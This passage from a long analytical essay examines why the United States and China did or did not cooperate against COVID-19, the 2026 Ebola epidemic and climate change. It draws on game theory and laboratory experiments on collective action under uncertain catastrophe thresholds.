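Even without a death toll, the campaign is strong evidence against the claim that shared threats overcome rivalry. The Pentagon discouraged people from taking a vaccine in the hope of weakening China's influence, which is the opposite of giving up an advantage to reduce a shared threat. American officers seem to have judged China's influence in the region more dangerous than additional infections there, even though those infections could spread to the United States.

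### The inquiry into the origin

In 2020, the WHO's member states asked it to study where the virus came from, and a joint team of international and Chinese experts worked in China in January and February 2021. The United States had demanded this inquiry, but Biden then ordered a separate 90-day review by American intelligence agencies. Seligsohn says the review produced nothing new and helped derail the WHO's work. Beijing objected to demands for an inspection of the Wuhan laboratory, and she doubts that Washington would have allowed foreigners to inspect one of its own government laboratories.

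The WHO then appointed a new group of 27 independent experts. Their final report, announced by WHO (2025), concluded that the available evidence favoured a natural jump from animals to people, either directly from bats or through another species. The group could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not provided hundreds of early viral sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information on work and safety at Wuhan's laboratories. According to Health Policy Watch, the group also lacked access to key American and German intelligence reports. The members did not all agree, and Global News reports that one resigned and three asked for their names to be removed. In a 2026 *Nature* article, excerpted in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID’s origins*, 23 of the original members repeated that most of the peer-reviewed evidence points to an animal source.

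Writing before that report, Seligsohn argued that China did not seem to be hiding anything it knew about the origin of the virus. She may be right that Chinese leaders do not know the answer, but they have withheld data that could help others find it. Foreign pressure cannot fully explain this secrecy. The AP found that Beijing began restricting research into the origin in early January 2020, before the American accusations, and fighting among Chinese officials and scientists also contributed.

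The American position has also hardened. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin of the virus. In July 2026 the Republican senator Rand Paul published Fauci's private diaries from the pandemic and accused him of misleading the country. Paul cited one entry to argue that Fauci had privately ruled out the Wuhan market, but NPR's *Rand Paul releases Anthony Fauci's pandemic-era diary notes* (2026) shows that Fauci went on to write in the same entry that the virus had jumped from animals to humans somewhere. By then, Americans were arguing about the origin as much with each other as with China.

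### Secrecy, neglect or hostility?

One explanation is Chinese secrecy. Scott McNabb, a former US CDC epidemiologist, told Reuters that "the problem was China", not the missing American staff. The timing supports him on the January delays. Chinese officials silenced doctors and laboratories before Washington had accused them of anything, and they withheld information from their own public and the WHO as well as from Americans. Local officials had also hidden SARS, when US–China relations were better. Hostility towards the United States therefore probably didn't cause the initial cover-up.

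But secrecy does not explain why cooperation failed to recover once China had acknowledged the danger. China covered up SARS for longer, yet by late April 2003 it was welcoming foreign experts, many of them from the US CDC. By 2020 China had much more expertise of its own and needed less help. American leaders also had to answer for a disaster at home, which they had not had to do in 2003. SARS had infected 75 Americans and killed none, while COVID-19 had killed nearly 130,000 by early July 2020, four months before an election.

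That gave Trump a strong motive to shift the blame, and the timing is consistent with it. His administration played down the virus for weeks and accused China more loudly as the American outbreak grew. Chinese officials had a similar motive, since they faced anger at home over their own delays and the treatment of Li Wenliang, who had died of the disease. Each government could protect itself by blaming the other, which made working together politically damaging for both.

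The third explanation is American neglect, which began before the virus appeared. Cuts had left the few remaining US staff in Beijing without regular contact with China CDC, so they learned little. But Gao's call to Redfield on 3 January shows that the two agencies could still warn each other. The most important failures came afterwards, when China withheld detailed information and the White House did not act on the warning it had.

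Hostility that predated the pandemic helps explain why the quarrel went so far. In 2019 Mark Esper, then US defence secretary, signed a secret order giving competition with China and Russia the same priority as active combat. It let commanders run propaganda operations against those countries over the State Department's objections, so the Pentagon had the authority for its vaccine campaign before the pandemic began. The shared threat of COVID-19 then strengthened the rivalry. One former senior Pentagon leader told Reuters that it gave such operations a "bolt of energy".

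The claim that rivals must cooperate when a catastrophe threatens both can be fairly tested against COVID-19 only from about March 2020. In January neither leadership was publicly treating the virus as a grave common danger. By 26 March both presidents were saying that they should cooperate against it, and cooperation still failed, which refutes the claim as a general rule. Graham Allison of Harvard had argued at the Tsinghua discussion that neither country could defeat the virus alone, so rational governments would have to cooperate. But each had a way to protect its own people without having to trust the other. China kept infections low for two years with lockdowns, and the United States developed vaccines without a Chinese partner, both at great expense.

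### What better cooperation might have changed

The best chance to limit the pandemic came in January 2020. According to later Chinese data, the outbreak grew 100- to 200-fold between 2 and 30 January. A public warning even a week earlier could have prevented many infections, but only Chinese officials could have issued it.

American staff in Beijing might have helped a little. Tom Frieden, who had led the US CDC under Obama, told Greenberg that they might have obtained critical information sooner. China CDC raised its internal alert to the second-highest level in early January but had no authority to tell the public. An American working inside the agency, as Quick had done, might have noticed how worried her colleagues were and told Washington.

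It is much less certain that Washington would have used the extra time. US CDC director Robert Redfield knew of the outbreak on 3 January and soon told Health Secretary Alex Azar, who tried to alert Trump. The CDC did not tell the public to prepare until 25 February, more than seven weeks later. Even if closer ties had given the United States better information, they could not have made the White House act on it.

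Cooperation might have saved more lives later, when vaccines were scarce. The two countries could have agreed on which populations each would supply, and studied how well their vaccines worked together. Seligsohn still recommended both in 2022, when COVAX, the international scheme to supply vaccines to poorer countries, had delivered only half the doses it promised.

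## Has health cooperation recovered, and what did the 2026 Ebola outbreak show?

COVID-19 gave both governments a reason to prepare together for the next outbreak, but they mostly moved further apart. When a large Ebola epidemic began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in May 2026, each country sent help, but neither announced anything like the laboratory partnership they had formed in Sierra Leone.

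### Official ties since 2021

The US CDC had cut its Beijing staff by more than two-thirds before the pandemic. Afterwards, the two governments narrowed their general agreement on scientific and technological cooperation, first signed in 1979. It was due to expire in August 2023. They extended it twice, by six months each time, let it lapse, and in December 2024 signed a five-year version limited to basic research. The new version excludes critical and emerging technologies and adds rules on researchers' safety and equal access to data. It allows joint health research but does not require it.

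The second Trump administration added restrictions of its own. In April 2025 the NIH stopped giving Chinese institutions access to its restricted databases of genetic and health data. A month later Trump ordered an end to federal funding for research in China that could make viruses more dangerous. China had restricted foreign scientists' use of its own data since 2018, so by then both governments were restricting each other's access to medical data.

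Trump also started to withdraw the United States from the WHO again after his inauguration in January 2025, and the exit became official a year later, according to DW. China stayed in, and in May 2025 its vice-premier, Liu Guozhong, promised the organisation $500 million over five years.

That same month the WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty meant to prevent a repeat of the failures of 2020. China supported it. The United States had left the negotiations, and in July 2025 it rejected amendments to the older international rules on reporting outbreaks.

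The most contentious part of the agreement is an unfinished annex on sharing pathogens and benefits. Under the planned exchange, a country that finds a dangerous virus would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In return, participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produced during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. The agreement can't open for signature until governments adopt the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

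The bargain addresses one failure by each country during COVID-19. China was slow to share the genome and patient data, and the United States put its own population first when vaccines were scarce. But the United States is outside the agreement and China isn't yet bound by it, so neither has accepted a duty to behave differently in the next pandemic.

### A second large Ebola epidemic

The 2026 epidemic is similar enough to the 2014 one in West Africa to compare them. It again involves an Ebola virus in a region far from the United States and China, and both countries again have reasons to help. The virus, Bundibugyo, is a different species from the one that caused the 2014 epidemic, and it has no approved vaccine or specific treatment.

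Laboratories confirmed the first cases on 15 May in Ituri, a province in eastern Congo. Two days later, the WHO's director-general declared an international emergency without waiting for his expert committee to meet. The epidemic still grew very fast. By 6 June, the WHO had counted 515 confirmed cases in the country. The WHO's latest bulletin, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), reports 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths by 2 December, making this the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record.

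New cases have stayed at about 470 a week since early October. Health workers are following up 79–84% of patients' contacts each week, below their 95% target, and fighting in the area is getting worse.

*Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026), by the American health policy organisation KFF, compares the two epidemics. The table combines KFF's figures, which run to late July, with figures from the WHO, China Daily and Huang.

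| | West Africa, 2014–16 | Congo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases and deaths | 28,610 and 11,323, including suspected cases | 12,550 and 6,209 by 2 December, confirmed only |
| Delay before the WHO declared an emergency | 141 days after the first cases | 2 days after confirmation |
| Vaccine | None at first; trials after 11 months | None at first; trials after 2 months |
| Armed conflict in the area | No | Yes |
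| American staff | Over 3,500 government personnel in all | 23 CDC field staff in Congo and over 100 in Uganda in July, plus an unknown number from the State Department |
| Chinese staff | About 1,200 in all | 12 specialists by mid-July, and a third medical team in August |

Both countries have sent far fewer people to the 2026 outbreak than they did to the 2014–16 epidemic. The 2014–16 staff figures cover the whole epidemic and the 2026 figures cover only the first months of the outbreak, but the gap is too large to be explained by that difference.

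### What Washington and Beijing sent

The US responded quickly. The CDC opened its emergency operations centre two days after laboratories confirmed the outbreak, compared with 110 days in 2014. According to the CDC (2026), the Congolese and Ugandan health ministries told it about the outbreak as soon as they had confirmed cases. The US therefore seems to have still received early warning after leaving the WHO.

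The United States has also been the largest donor. By 5 August the State Department had announced more than $512 million in direct aid, according to its *Ebola Response Update* (2026). An earlier US pledge of $375 million was 41% of all donor pledges, according to KFF, the same share as in West Africa. But in mid-June less than 10% of the money donors had pledged had arrived, according to The Straits Times' *US CDC activates US$107 million in emergency funding for Ebola response* (2026).

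But the administration had weakened the organisations that once did this work. USAID, which led the American response in 2014, no longer exists. Two State Department bureaus, which have also lost staff, have taken over its role. Elon Musk, who led the administration's cost-cutting drive, admitted in February 2025 that he had "accidentally" and briefly ended some Ebola programmes, but DW cites a later newspaper report that the government had not restored all of them.

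Washington also put much of its effort into keeping the virus out. It barred anyone, including American citizens, who had recently been in Congo from flying to the United States. In 2014, by contrast, it had screened travellers and let them in. It also sent two infected American health workers to Germany for treatment and made seven aid workers quarantine in Kenya.

China's first team, five specialists, reached Kinshasa on 2 June for a three-month mission. Nyabiage's *Chinese team arrives in DR Congo to help fight Ebola* (2026) reports that the outbreak is in a mining region with large Chinese investments, and that the team was also there to advise Chinese companies and residents. A second team arrived in July. According to Xinhua's *China's third medical expert team arrives in DR Congo* (2026), a third followed on 1 August and included customs officials to help with border checks.

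*Chinese medical experts share frontline experience in tackling Africa's second-largest Ebola outbreak* (Zhao, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes members of the third team helping to train village health workers to recognise Ebola and advising on how to report cases faster. This work is useful because most deaths occur at home rather than in a treatment centre, but it is much smaller than China's effort in Sierra Leone.

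The United States committed far more money to the Ebola response than China did. By 17 July China had given $4.5 million to the African response, according to Xinhua's *Africa CDC commends China for support in Ebola response* (2026). The American pledge at that point was about 83 times as large. This ratio is rough, because the $4.5 million seems to leave out emergency aid that China gave directly to Congo and the cost of its experts. In 2014 American funding was between 14 and 38 times China's, depending on the method of counting. China did send people and attract attention in 2026, but the funding figures don't fit the headline on Nyabiage's article, which quotes a description of China as "filling US void".

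### Did they work together?

The two countries came closest to cooperating in Kampala, Uganda, where Africa CDC and the WHO run a joint team that coordinates the response across the continent. WHO's *Bundibugyo Ebola Virus Continental Preparedness and Response Plan* (2026) divides the work into 14 groups. It lists the US CDC as a co-leader of the disease surveillance and laboratory groups but gives no Chinese organisation a role.

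In July, at the invitation of Africa CDC and the WHO, China CDC sent two experts who had worked in Sierra Leone during the earlier epidemic to join the team. China Daily's *China CDC experts join intl Ebola fight* (2026) reports that one, the virologist Wang Huanyu, would join the laboratory group and help expand local testing. That assignment would put a Chinese virologist in a group that the US CDC helped to lead, ten years after the two agencies had shared the laboratory at Jui.

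There is no public sign that this led to joint work. China Daily doesn't mention the Americans, and KFF's long comparison doesn't mention China. Chinese reports describe Chinese experts meeting the head of Congo's biomedical research institute (CGTN) or the Red Cross federation, but not American officials. KFF says the United States is not formally coordinating with the WHO, for the first time in a major Ebola outbreak. That would make contact through the Kampala team harder even if both sides wanted it.

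These sources are mostly public announcements from June to September. They would probably have included a shared laboratory or a joint mission, since both governments publicised such work in 2015. They could easily leave out two scientists comparing test results in Kampala, or cooperation that began in the autumn. The safest conclusion is that the two governments acted in parallel and that any joint work was too small or too discreet for either to announce.

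Beijing used the outbreak to criticise Washington. In *Epidemics Know No Borders* (Jiang 2026), an article for Ethiopian newspapers, China's ambassador to the African Union wrote that "one major country", almost certainly the United States, had cut its health aid to Africa and used the rest to extract concessions over data and resources. The complaint about cuts had some basis, because a health agreement that Washington signed with Congo in February, three months before the outbreak, reduces American funding over time. But the ambassador did not mention that the United States gave far more than China to fight Ebola. In 2014, by contrast, Chinese diplomats had presented that year's Ebola epidemic as an opportunity to work with Americans.

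### Why 2026 differed from 2014

Rivalry is an obvious explanation for the missing partnership, but other things also changed between the two epidemics.

Vaccines explain little of the difference, because doctors had none at the start of either epidemic and both responses badly needed foreign research. Mapp Biopharmaceutical, the American maker of ZMapp, was involved in both, and in 2026 it agreed to send doses of a new experimental antibody treatment to Congo.

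The danger to outsiders does not either. American officials called the risk to the United States low, but they could have said the same in the summer of 2014. Uganda had reported 20 cases by mid-July, and in early October the WHO reported a fatal imported case in Kenya and the evacuation of an infected health worker to the Netherlands. The WHO's director-general has warned that the current epidemic could outgrow the one in West Africa. That is alarming, but much less so than the projection that moved American officials in 2014.

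The fighting in eastern Congo matters more. During the outbreak there in 2018–20, the United States kept its staff away from the front lines for their safety. The same concern may have limited the number of foreign staff in 2026, giving Americans and Chinese fewer chances to work together. The danger would affect Chinese teams as much as American ones, whatever the state of relations between their governments.

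Africans also needed less outside direction. Africa CDC, founded after the earlier epidemic, now leads the response with the WHO, and the United States and China can each support it without dealing with the other. That is good for Africa, but it gives Washington and Beijing one less practical reason to talk.

The largest difference from 2014 was in the leaders' involvement. Obama and Xi had both taken up that epidemic themselves. When the 2026 epidemic began, the White House had no office in charge of international outbreaks, and it did not appoint a director for biological emergencies until July. A Chinese vice-premier, not Xi, spoke by video to the African summit on Ebola (Xinhua, 2026).

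When Xi visited Washington in September, Congo had more than 7,000 confirmed cases. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists what the presidents agreed on, including trade, Iran, AI and the loan of two pandas to a zoo in Atlanta. Ebola isn't on the list. The two men were on good terms at the time, so it was probably left out because neither thought the epidemic important enough to raise. By then, few officials remained whose job was to suggest it.

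The two governments could still run joint operations. According to the same list, their police had worked together on several drug cases and arrested dozens of suspects in both countries. Beijing had suspended cooperation on drugs in 2022, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and resumed it when Biden met Xi in November 2023. In 2025 Trump put tariffs on Chinese goods over fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that kills tens of thousands of Americans a year, and halved them that November after China promised tighter controls. Fentanyl is mainly an American problem, so fear of a common danger can't explain China's help. Washington cared enough about the drug to bargain over it, but made no comparable effort to enlist China against Ebola.

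## When do theory and experiments say that fear of catastrophe produces cooperation?

COVID-19 endangered Americans and Chinese far more than Ebola did in 2014, yet their governments cooperated less against it. The size of a shared danger is therefore a poor guide to how rivals will respond. A better guide, from game theory (the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose), is how much each state's own restraint lowers the chance of disaster.

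Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, developed this idea for climate change in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013). He found that when no authority can enforce a treaty, fear of a catastrophic threshold can hold it together if governments know where the threshold lies, but usually can't if they are unsure.

### Why the threshold matters

In an example with two states, each gives up 4 units of benefit if it holds back from a dangerous activity, and each loses 20 if the activity causes a catastrophe. In one version, catastrophe is certain unless both hold back. In the other, each state that goes ahead adds 15 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, which adds 3 to each state's expected loss.

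| What the states do | Catastrophe certain unless both hold back | Each failure adds a 15% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | −4 each | −4 each |
| One goes ahead alone | −20 for that state, −24 for the other | −3 for that state, −7 for the other |
| Both go ahead | −20 each | −6 each |

When catastrophe is certain unless both states hold back, a state that expects the other to hold back will do the same, because it would rather lose 4 than 20. But a state that expects the other to go ahead will go ahead too, because holding back would raise its loss from 20 to 24. Mutual restraint and mutual failure are therefore both stable, and game theorists call this a coordination problem. The states need only assure each other that they will hold back, and a treaty can do that without penalties because, as Barrett puts it, "nature herself enforces an agreement".

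With a 15% risk per failure, a state that goes ahead avoids a loss of 4 but takes on a loss of 3, whatever the other state does. Both therefore go ahead and each loses 6, although each would have lost only 4 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and assurances don't solve it, because a state that fully trusts the other still does better by going ahead. In both versions, the catastrophe is equally bad and both states know how bad it is.

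The dilemma arises only for a middle range of risks. If each state's failure to hold back added more than 20 percentage points to the risk, either state would hold back alone. If it added less than 10, restraint would not be worth its cost even to the pair. With ten states and the same costs, the dilemma would arise between 2 and 20 points, because each failure would harm more countries. In this respect, a danger that two powers control is easier to manage than one that depends on everybody. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* names China and the United States as emitters large enough to face a coordination problem over a known climate threshold.

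A larger catastrophe can also remove the dilemma. At 15% per failure, a loss above about 27 would make each state hold back regardless of what the other did. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that the expected benefit of cutting emissions is infinite if the harm from climate change has no upper bound and the probability of ever greater harm falls slowly enough. Barrett points out that every country should then cut as fast as it could without waiting for the others. Governments don't behave that way. The economist Kenneth Arrow also noted that Weitzman's assumption of unbounded harm implies that people would pay anything to reduce their own risk of death.

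Barrett's full model has many countries, each of which chooses how much to cut. With *N* countries, each unit of cuts gives every country a benefit *b*, and cutting *q* units costs a country *cq*²/2. If total cuts fall below a threshold *T*, every country loses *X*. Avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the group when

*X* ≥ (*c*/2)(*T*/*N* − *bN*/*c*)²

but each country will do its share, given that the others do theirs, only when

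*X* ≥ (*c*/2)(*T*/*N* − *b*/*c*)².

Barrett gives an example with 20 countries, *b* and *c* equal to 1, and a threshold of 600. The group should avoid the catastrophe if each country would lose at least 50, but restraint is stable only if each would lose at least 420.5. If the threshold could instead lie anywhere from 590 to 610, the group should eliminate the risk once the loss reaches 55, but countries will coordinate to do so only if it reaches 8,703. An uncertainty of less than 2% either way raises the loss needed for stable restraint about twentyfold.

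The difference arises because a small shortfall brings on the whole catastrophe when the threshold is known, but only slightly raises its probability when the threshold is uncertain. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be doesn't weaken the incentive to cooperate in this way, because countries can base their decisions on the average loss. Barrett's example is the millennium computer bug, which had a known date and unknown consequences. He jokes that a doomsday machine, programmed to cause a catastrophe at a set level of greenhouse gases, would solve the problem.

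### When going ahead offers a prize

A dangerous activity may also offer a reward, which can lead a state to accept the risk. Suppose a state's payoff is −20 from catastrophe and −4 from holding back. It thinks that going ahead alone carries a 50% chance of catastrophe and otherwise brings a gain of 14. The expected payoff from going ahead is half of −20 plus half of 14, or −3, so the state goes ahead. Without the reward, the expected payoff would be −10, and the state would hold back.

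With the same prize, a state that put the chance of catastrophe above about 53% would hold back. Two governments that both regard the danger as grave could therefore make opposite choices because their estimates differ slightly. The one that held back would expect, by its own estimate, to lose more than 14, since it would bear the burden of restraint and still face the catastrophe.

### Total effort, weakest effort and restraint

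In his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett sorts global public goods, which are benefits no country can keep from another, by the kind of effort they need. A stable climate depends on the total effort of all countries, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. Each country is therefore tempted to leave the cuts to others.

Eradicating a disease depends on the country that makes the weakest effort, because if the virus survives there, it can reinfect the rest. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign against smallpox during the Cold War, and neither stood to gain by letting the virus survive elsewhere.

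Some other goods, such as an end to nuclear testing, require states to refrain from an action. Mutual restraint may cost little money, but each state gives up an option it might want and has to know whether the others have done the same. The success of such restraint can depend on total effort or on the weakest effort. In the two-state example, the weakest effort decides the outcome if one failure makes catastrophe certain, while total effort decides it if each failure adds 15% to the risk.

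### Who gains more?

So far the two states have cared only about their own losses. Realists, who think states must provide for their own security because nobody else will, regard that as a mistake. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states also resist deals that help a partner more, since the partner may become an enemy. He wrote a state's satisfaction as

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

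where *V* is its own payoff, *W* is its partner's, and *k* measures how much it cares about the gap between them.

The formula makes restraint harder in the two-state example. A state that goes ahead alone ends up 4 ahead of its partner, because the partner loses 4 by holding back and the catastrophe would hit both equally. If *k* is 1, the state will hold back only if going ahead adds at least 40 percentage points to the risk, twice the earlier figure. It would still hold back if going ahead made catastrophe certain, unless *k* were above 4. The prize of 14 makes the objection stronger, because a state that takes the gamble expects to end up 11 ahead of one that doesn't. Relative gains therefore matter most when a risky activity promises an advantage, and least when disaster is certain and would hit both states equally.

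Institutionalists, such as the political scientist Robert Keohane, reply that the fear of being cheated is often the larger obstacle, and that treaties, inspections and regular meetings can reduce it. They also stress that states face the same choice repeatedly. In the 15% example, a state that goes ahead gains 1 this year, but if the other state then stops holding back, both lose 6 instead of 4 in each later year. Restraint is the better choice if next year matters at least a third as much as this one. This holds only if each state can see what the other did, and if neither a catastrophe nor a decisive lead ends the contest first.

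Barrett is more doubtful about threats of this kind. A state that punishes a cheat by abandoning its own restraint also hurts itself, so it will be tempted to forgive and renegotiate, and the cheat knows this. He prefers to change the incentives, as the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it. Once enough countries had joined, the rest lost more by staying out than they gained by leaving the work to others.

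In 1991 two other political scientists, Robert Powell and Duncan Snidal, narrowed the realist objection. Powell argued that relative gains matter when a state could use its advantage to attack, and Snidal showed that they matter less as the number of states grows. Snidal's result is discouraging for Washington and Beijing, because relative gains matter most in a contest between two dominant powers. Barrett's model is more encouraging, because it shows that a treaty among no more than three countries can sustain full cooperation even in a dilemma. Having only two powers therefore reduces the temptation to leave the work to others but intensifies the rivalry.

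### What players did in the laboratory

Milinski and colleagues tested a game of this kind with students in 2008. As Barrett describes it, each member of a group of six received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, each had a 90% chance of losing it. Giving €2 every round would leave each player with €20, while giving nothing would leave an average of €4. Only five of the ten groups reached the target. Barrett thinks the others failed mainly because the players could not communicate and so could not agree on shares.

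Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten, whose members could exchange proposals and pledges. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few, each member lost about €15. Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips. Others knew only that the number lay between 100 and 200, and a computerised spinning wheel determined it after they had bought their chips.

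Groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss in 18 of 20 games. In each of the two failures, one player bought far fewer chips than promised. Groups that did not know the threshold suffered the loss in all 20 games, though they had proposed higher totals than the other groups. Where only the threshold was uncertain, groups proposed 166 chips on average but bought just 77. Knowing the exact size of the loss made no significant difference, as Barrett's theory had predicted.

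*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports a second experiment, which varied how uncertain the threshold was. A player who bought one fewer of the expensive chips saved €1.00 but lost a €0.05 payment, for a net gain of €0.95. The theory predicts that groups will cooperate only if the player's expected loss from the missing chip is more than €0.95.

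| Chips needed | Expected loss from one chip fewer | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

As the theory predicted, cooperation broke down when the range widened from 10 chips to 20. At 145–155, the six groups that did not guarantee their safety still had at least a 30% chance of being safe. The results for 150 and 100–200 match those in the earlier paper, so the two papers probably share some sessions and are not fully independent tests.

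Fear of an uncertain catastrophe still made players do more, but not enough to avoid the loss. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), groups facing an uncertain threshold for catastrophe bought an average of 77 chips, compared with 49 for groups facing no catastrophe.

In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell report a newer experiment with 750 people recruited online, which found a less extreme pattern. Players in groups of five each received 40 tokens and could contribute toward a group threshold over ten rounds. If the group missed the threshold, they lost 90% of their remaining tokens. When the threshold was 100 tokens, half of what the group owned, every group that knew the threshold reached it. Of the groups told only that it lay between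 50 and 150, 80% also gave at least 100.

Groups found it harder to cooperate when they had to contribute more. When they knew the threshold was 150 tokens, only 64% succeeded, and when they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, just 28% gave at least 150. Some groups learned halfway through that the threshold was higher than they had thought, between 145 and 155. They then gave more, but only 36% reached 150, which was not significantly more than the 28% of groups given the wider range. Precise knowledge of a danger may therefore fail to produce restraint if it arrives late or if restraint requires a large sacrifice.

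### Rivals with a common task

Players in these games had no reason to dislike one another, but the psychologist Muzafer Sherif studied groups that were hostile to each other. In 1954 he and his colleagues ran a summer camp for 22 boys at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma and divided them into two teams. Sherif's *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* describes how the teams formed separately and then competed. The boys developed insulting stereotypes of the other team and avoided its members even during pleasant activities. The staff then gave them tasks that required both teams, such as restoring the camp's water supply, and the hostility declined.

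The Robbers Cave experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. According to Australian Book Review's discussion of a critical history by Gina Perry, Sherif had abandoned a nearly identical study in 1953 when it did not go to plan, and then suppressed it. Perry also found that the researchers had steered the boys' behaviour at Robbers Cave. Even at face value, the result concerns joint action on a task, repairing a water supply, that helped both teams and required neither to give up an advantage over the other. The staff had also created the rivalry only a short time before.

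### What survey experiments add

The closest survey experiments on US–China cooperation concern trade and technology. Schweinberger (2022) ran parallel experiments in both countries and found evidence that people in a declining power are more critical of economic cooperation than people in a rising one, because they worry about unequal gains. Grieco's argument may therefore apply to voters as well as governments.

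Hostile policies can also reduce public support for cooperation. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports three survey experiments in China, in which American protectionism made people less supportive of trade, partly because they wanted to retaliate. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation gave the same result. A government that restricts trade with its rival may make it harder for the rival's leaders to defend cooperation at home.

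In *The social dilemma of climate policy*, a survey of 604 people in Germany and the United States, even people worried about climate change were reluctant to support climate policies in their own country if they believed that people in the other country did not support such policies. This fits the coordination problem, in which fear leads to action only when each side expects the other to act. But the survey cannot show which belief came first, because people who doubt such policies may assume that foreigners doubt them too.

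Polls provide little evidence that the Chinese public sees common dangers as the main reason to work with Americans. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, 56% of respondents named economic ties as the most important basis for relations, and 27% named common security interests. These studies did not include a direct test, in which researchers would describe a shared catastrophe to a random half of respondents and compare their support for cooperation with that of the rest.

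### From students to states

Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026), in *How well do economic games model collective climate action?*, reviewed 165 studies, 92 of which used only students. In 148 of the studies, players started with no existing cooperation, whereas the United States and China bring decades of agreements and grievances to any negotiation. In most games, players chose whether to give money. Only a minority of games had players choose whether to refrain from taking something, which is closer to what restraint requires of a state. The review also cites two studies in which cooperation in a game did not necessarily predict players' donations for carbon credits in a separate task.

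Other differences matter more for rival powers. The experimenters told players the odds, while governments may disagree about whether a danger exists at all. No player could use the winnings to threaten another, so the games leave out the relative gains that realists worry about. The students also decided for themselves and had no successors whom they could bind or who could overrule them. The experiments are good evidence that an uncertain threshold makes it more tempting to break a promise, but their success rates are not estimates of how likely two governments are to cooperate.

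Some of the differences make cooperation easier for states. Governments can inspect one another, punish cheating and keep negotiating until they agree. The Magdeburg students exchanged one round of proposals and pledges before they had to choose, while American and Chinese officials spent nine months on the 2014 climate announcement.

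## What separates the cases where cooperation worked from those where it failed?

Laboratory games leave out history and domestic politics, which shaped much of what the US and China did about climate change and disease. The table scores five cases on the four tests and the four depths of cooperation. Giving up an advantage is both a test and the deepest form of cooperation, so it has only one row.

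| | Climate deal, 2014 | Climate since 2014 | Ebola, 2014–15 | COVID-19 | Ebola, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both leaderships saw a common danger | Partly | Only under Obama and Biden | Yes, but a distant one | In words, from March 2020 | Little sign of it |
| They did something they would not have done anyway | A little | A little | Probably | Almost nothing | No sign of it |
| Cooperation lasted through a quarrel | Yes, through mild ones | No | Not tested | No | Not tested |
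| Talk | Yes | On and off | Yes | Briefly | None reported |
| Parallel action | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Joint action | Small projects | Mostly lapsed | Shared laboratory work | Mostly among scientists | None reported |
| Costly restraint (giving up an advantage) | No | No | No | No | No |

In every case, both governments took some action of their own, as governments usually do against a virus or a warming climate whatever their rivals do, but neither held back in a way that required a sacrifice. The cases differ in how much the two governments talked and worked together, and the two cases from 2014 went best by that measure. The governments did the least together against Ebola in 2026, but COVID-19 was the worse failure because they also worked against each other.

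### Size and speed

COVID-19 was the largest and most immediate of these dangers but did not lead to the most cooperation, so severity alone is not enough to produce it. Ebola in 2014 barely affected either country. A Liberian traveller died of it in Dallas after infecting two nurses, who survived (Busby 2026, *The Ebola Outbreak Is a Test of International Health Cooperation*). American and Chinese scientists still shared a laboratory to fight the disease.

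A severe danger can still bring rivals together. In *Major Power Rivalry and the Management of Global Threats*, Jones (2021) argues that the major powers' interests align closely only in extreme situations. He thinks their fullest cooperation on a global problem was probably during the 2008 financial crisis. The United States made nearly $5 trillion available at home and to its allies, and governments promised each other to avoid protectionism. China refused to join Russia in trying to end the dollar's role as a reserve currency.

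How fast a crisis moves does not explain the pattern either. Officials took nine months to negotiate the climate deal, which is too long when an outbreak is growing a hundredfold in a month. Lack of time may help explain the failures of January 2020, but the two governments had time to cooperate on vaccines later that year and did not. In 2008, speed seems to have helped. Jones thinks the pace of the crisis and central banks' ability to act out of public view reduced domestic opposition.

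### Where the danger began and who took the blame

Cooperation may also depend on where an epidemic occurs. In a Carnegie commentary, *Can the United States and China Cooperate on the Coronavirus?*, Haenle and Tcheyan (2020) observed that Washington and Beijing might still cooperate on other countries' epidemics, but that an epidemic in one of their own was "another story". They were writing in February 2020, when most known cases were still in China and Beijing had not answered the US CDC's offer of experts. They suggested that Beijing might distrust Americans, fear looking incapable or want to keep control of information.

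This fits Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19. It also fits H7N9, a bird flu that experts thought might cause the next pandemic. Chinese officials refused to share full samples of it in 2018 and 2019, according to Thomas Wright, then at the Brookings Institution, in Majalla's reprint of his 2021 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The Center Cannot Hold*.

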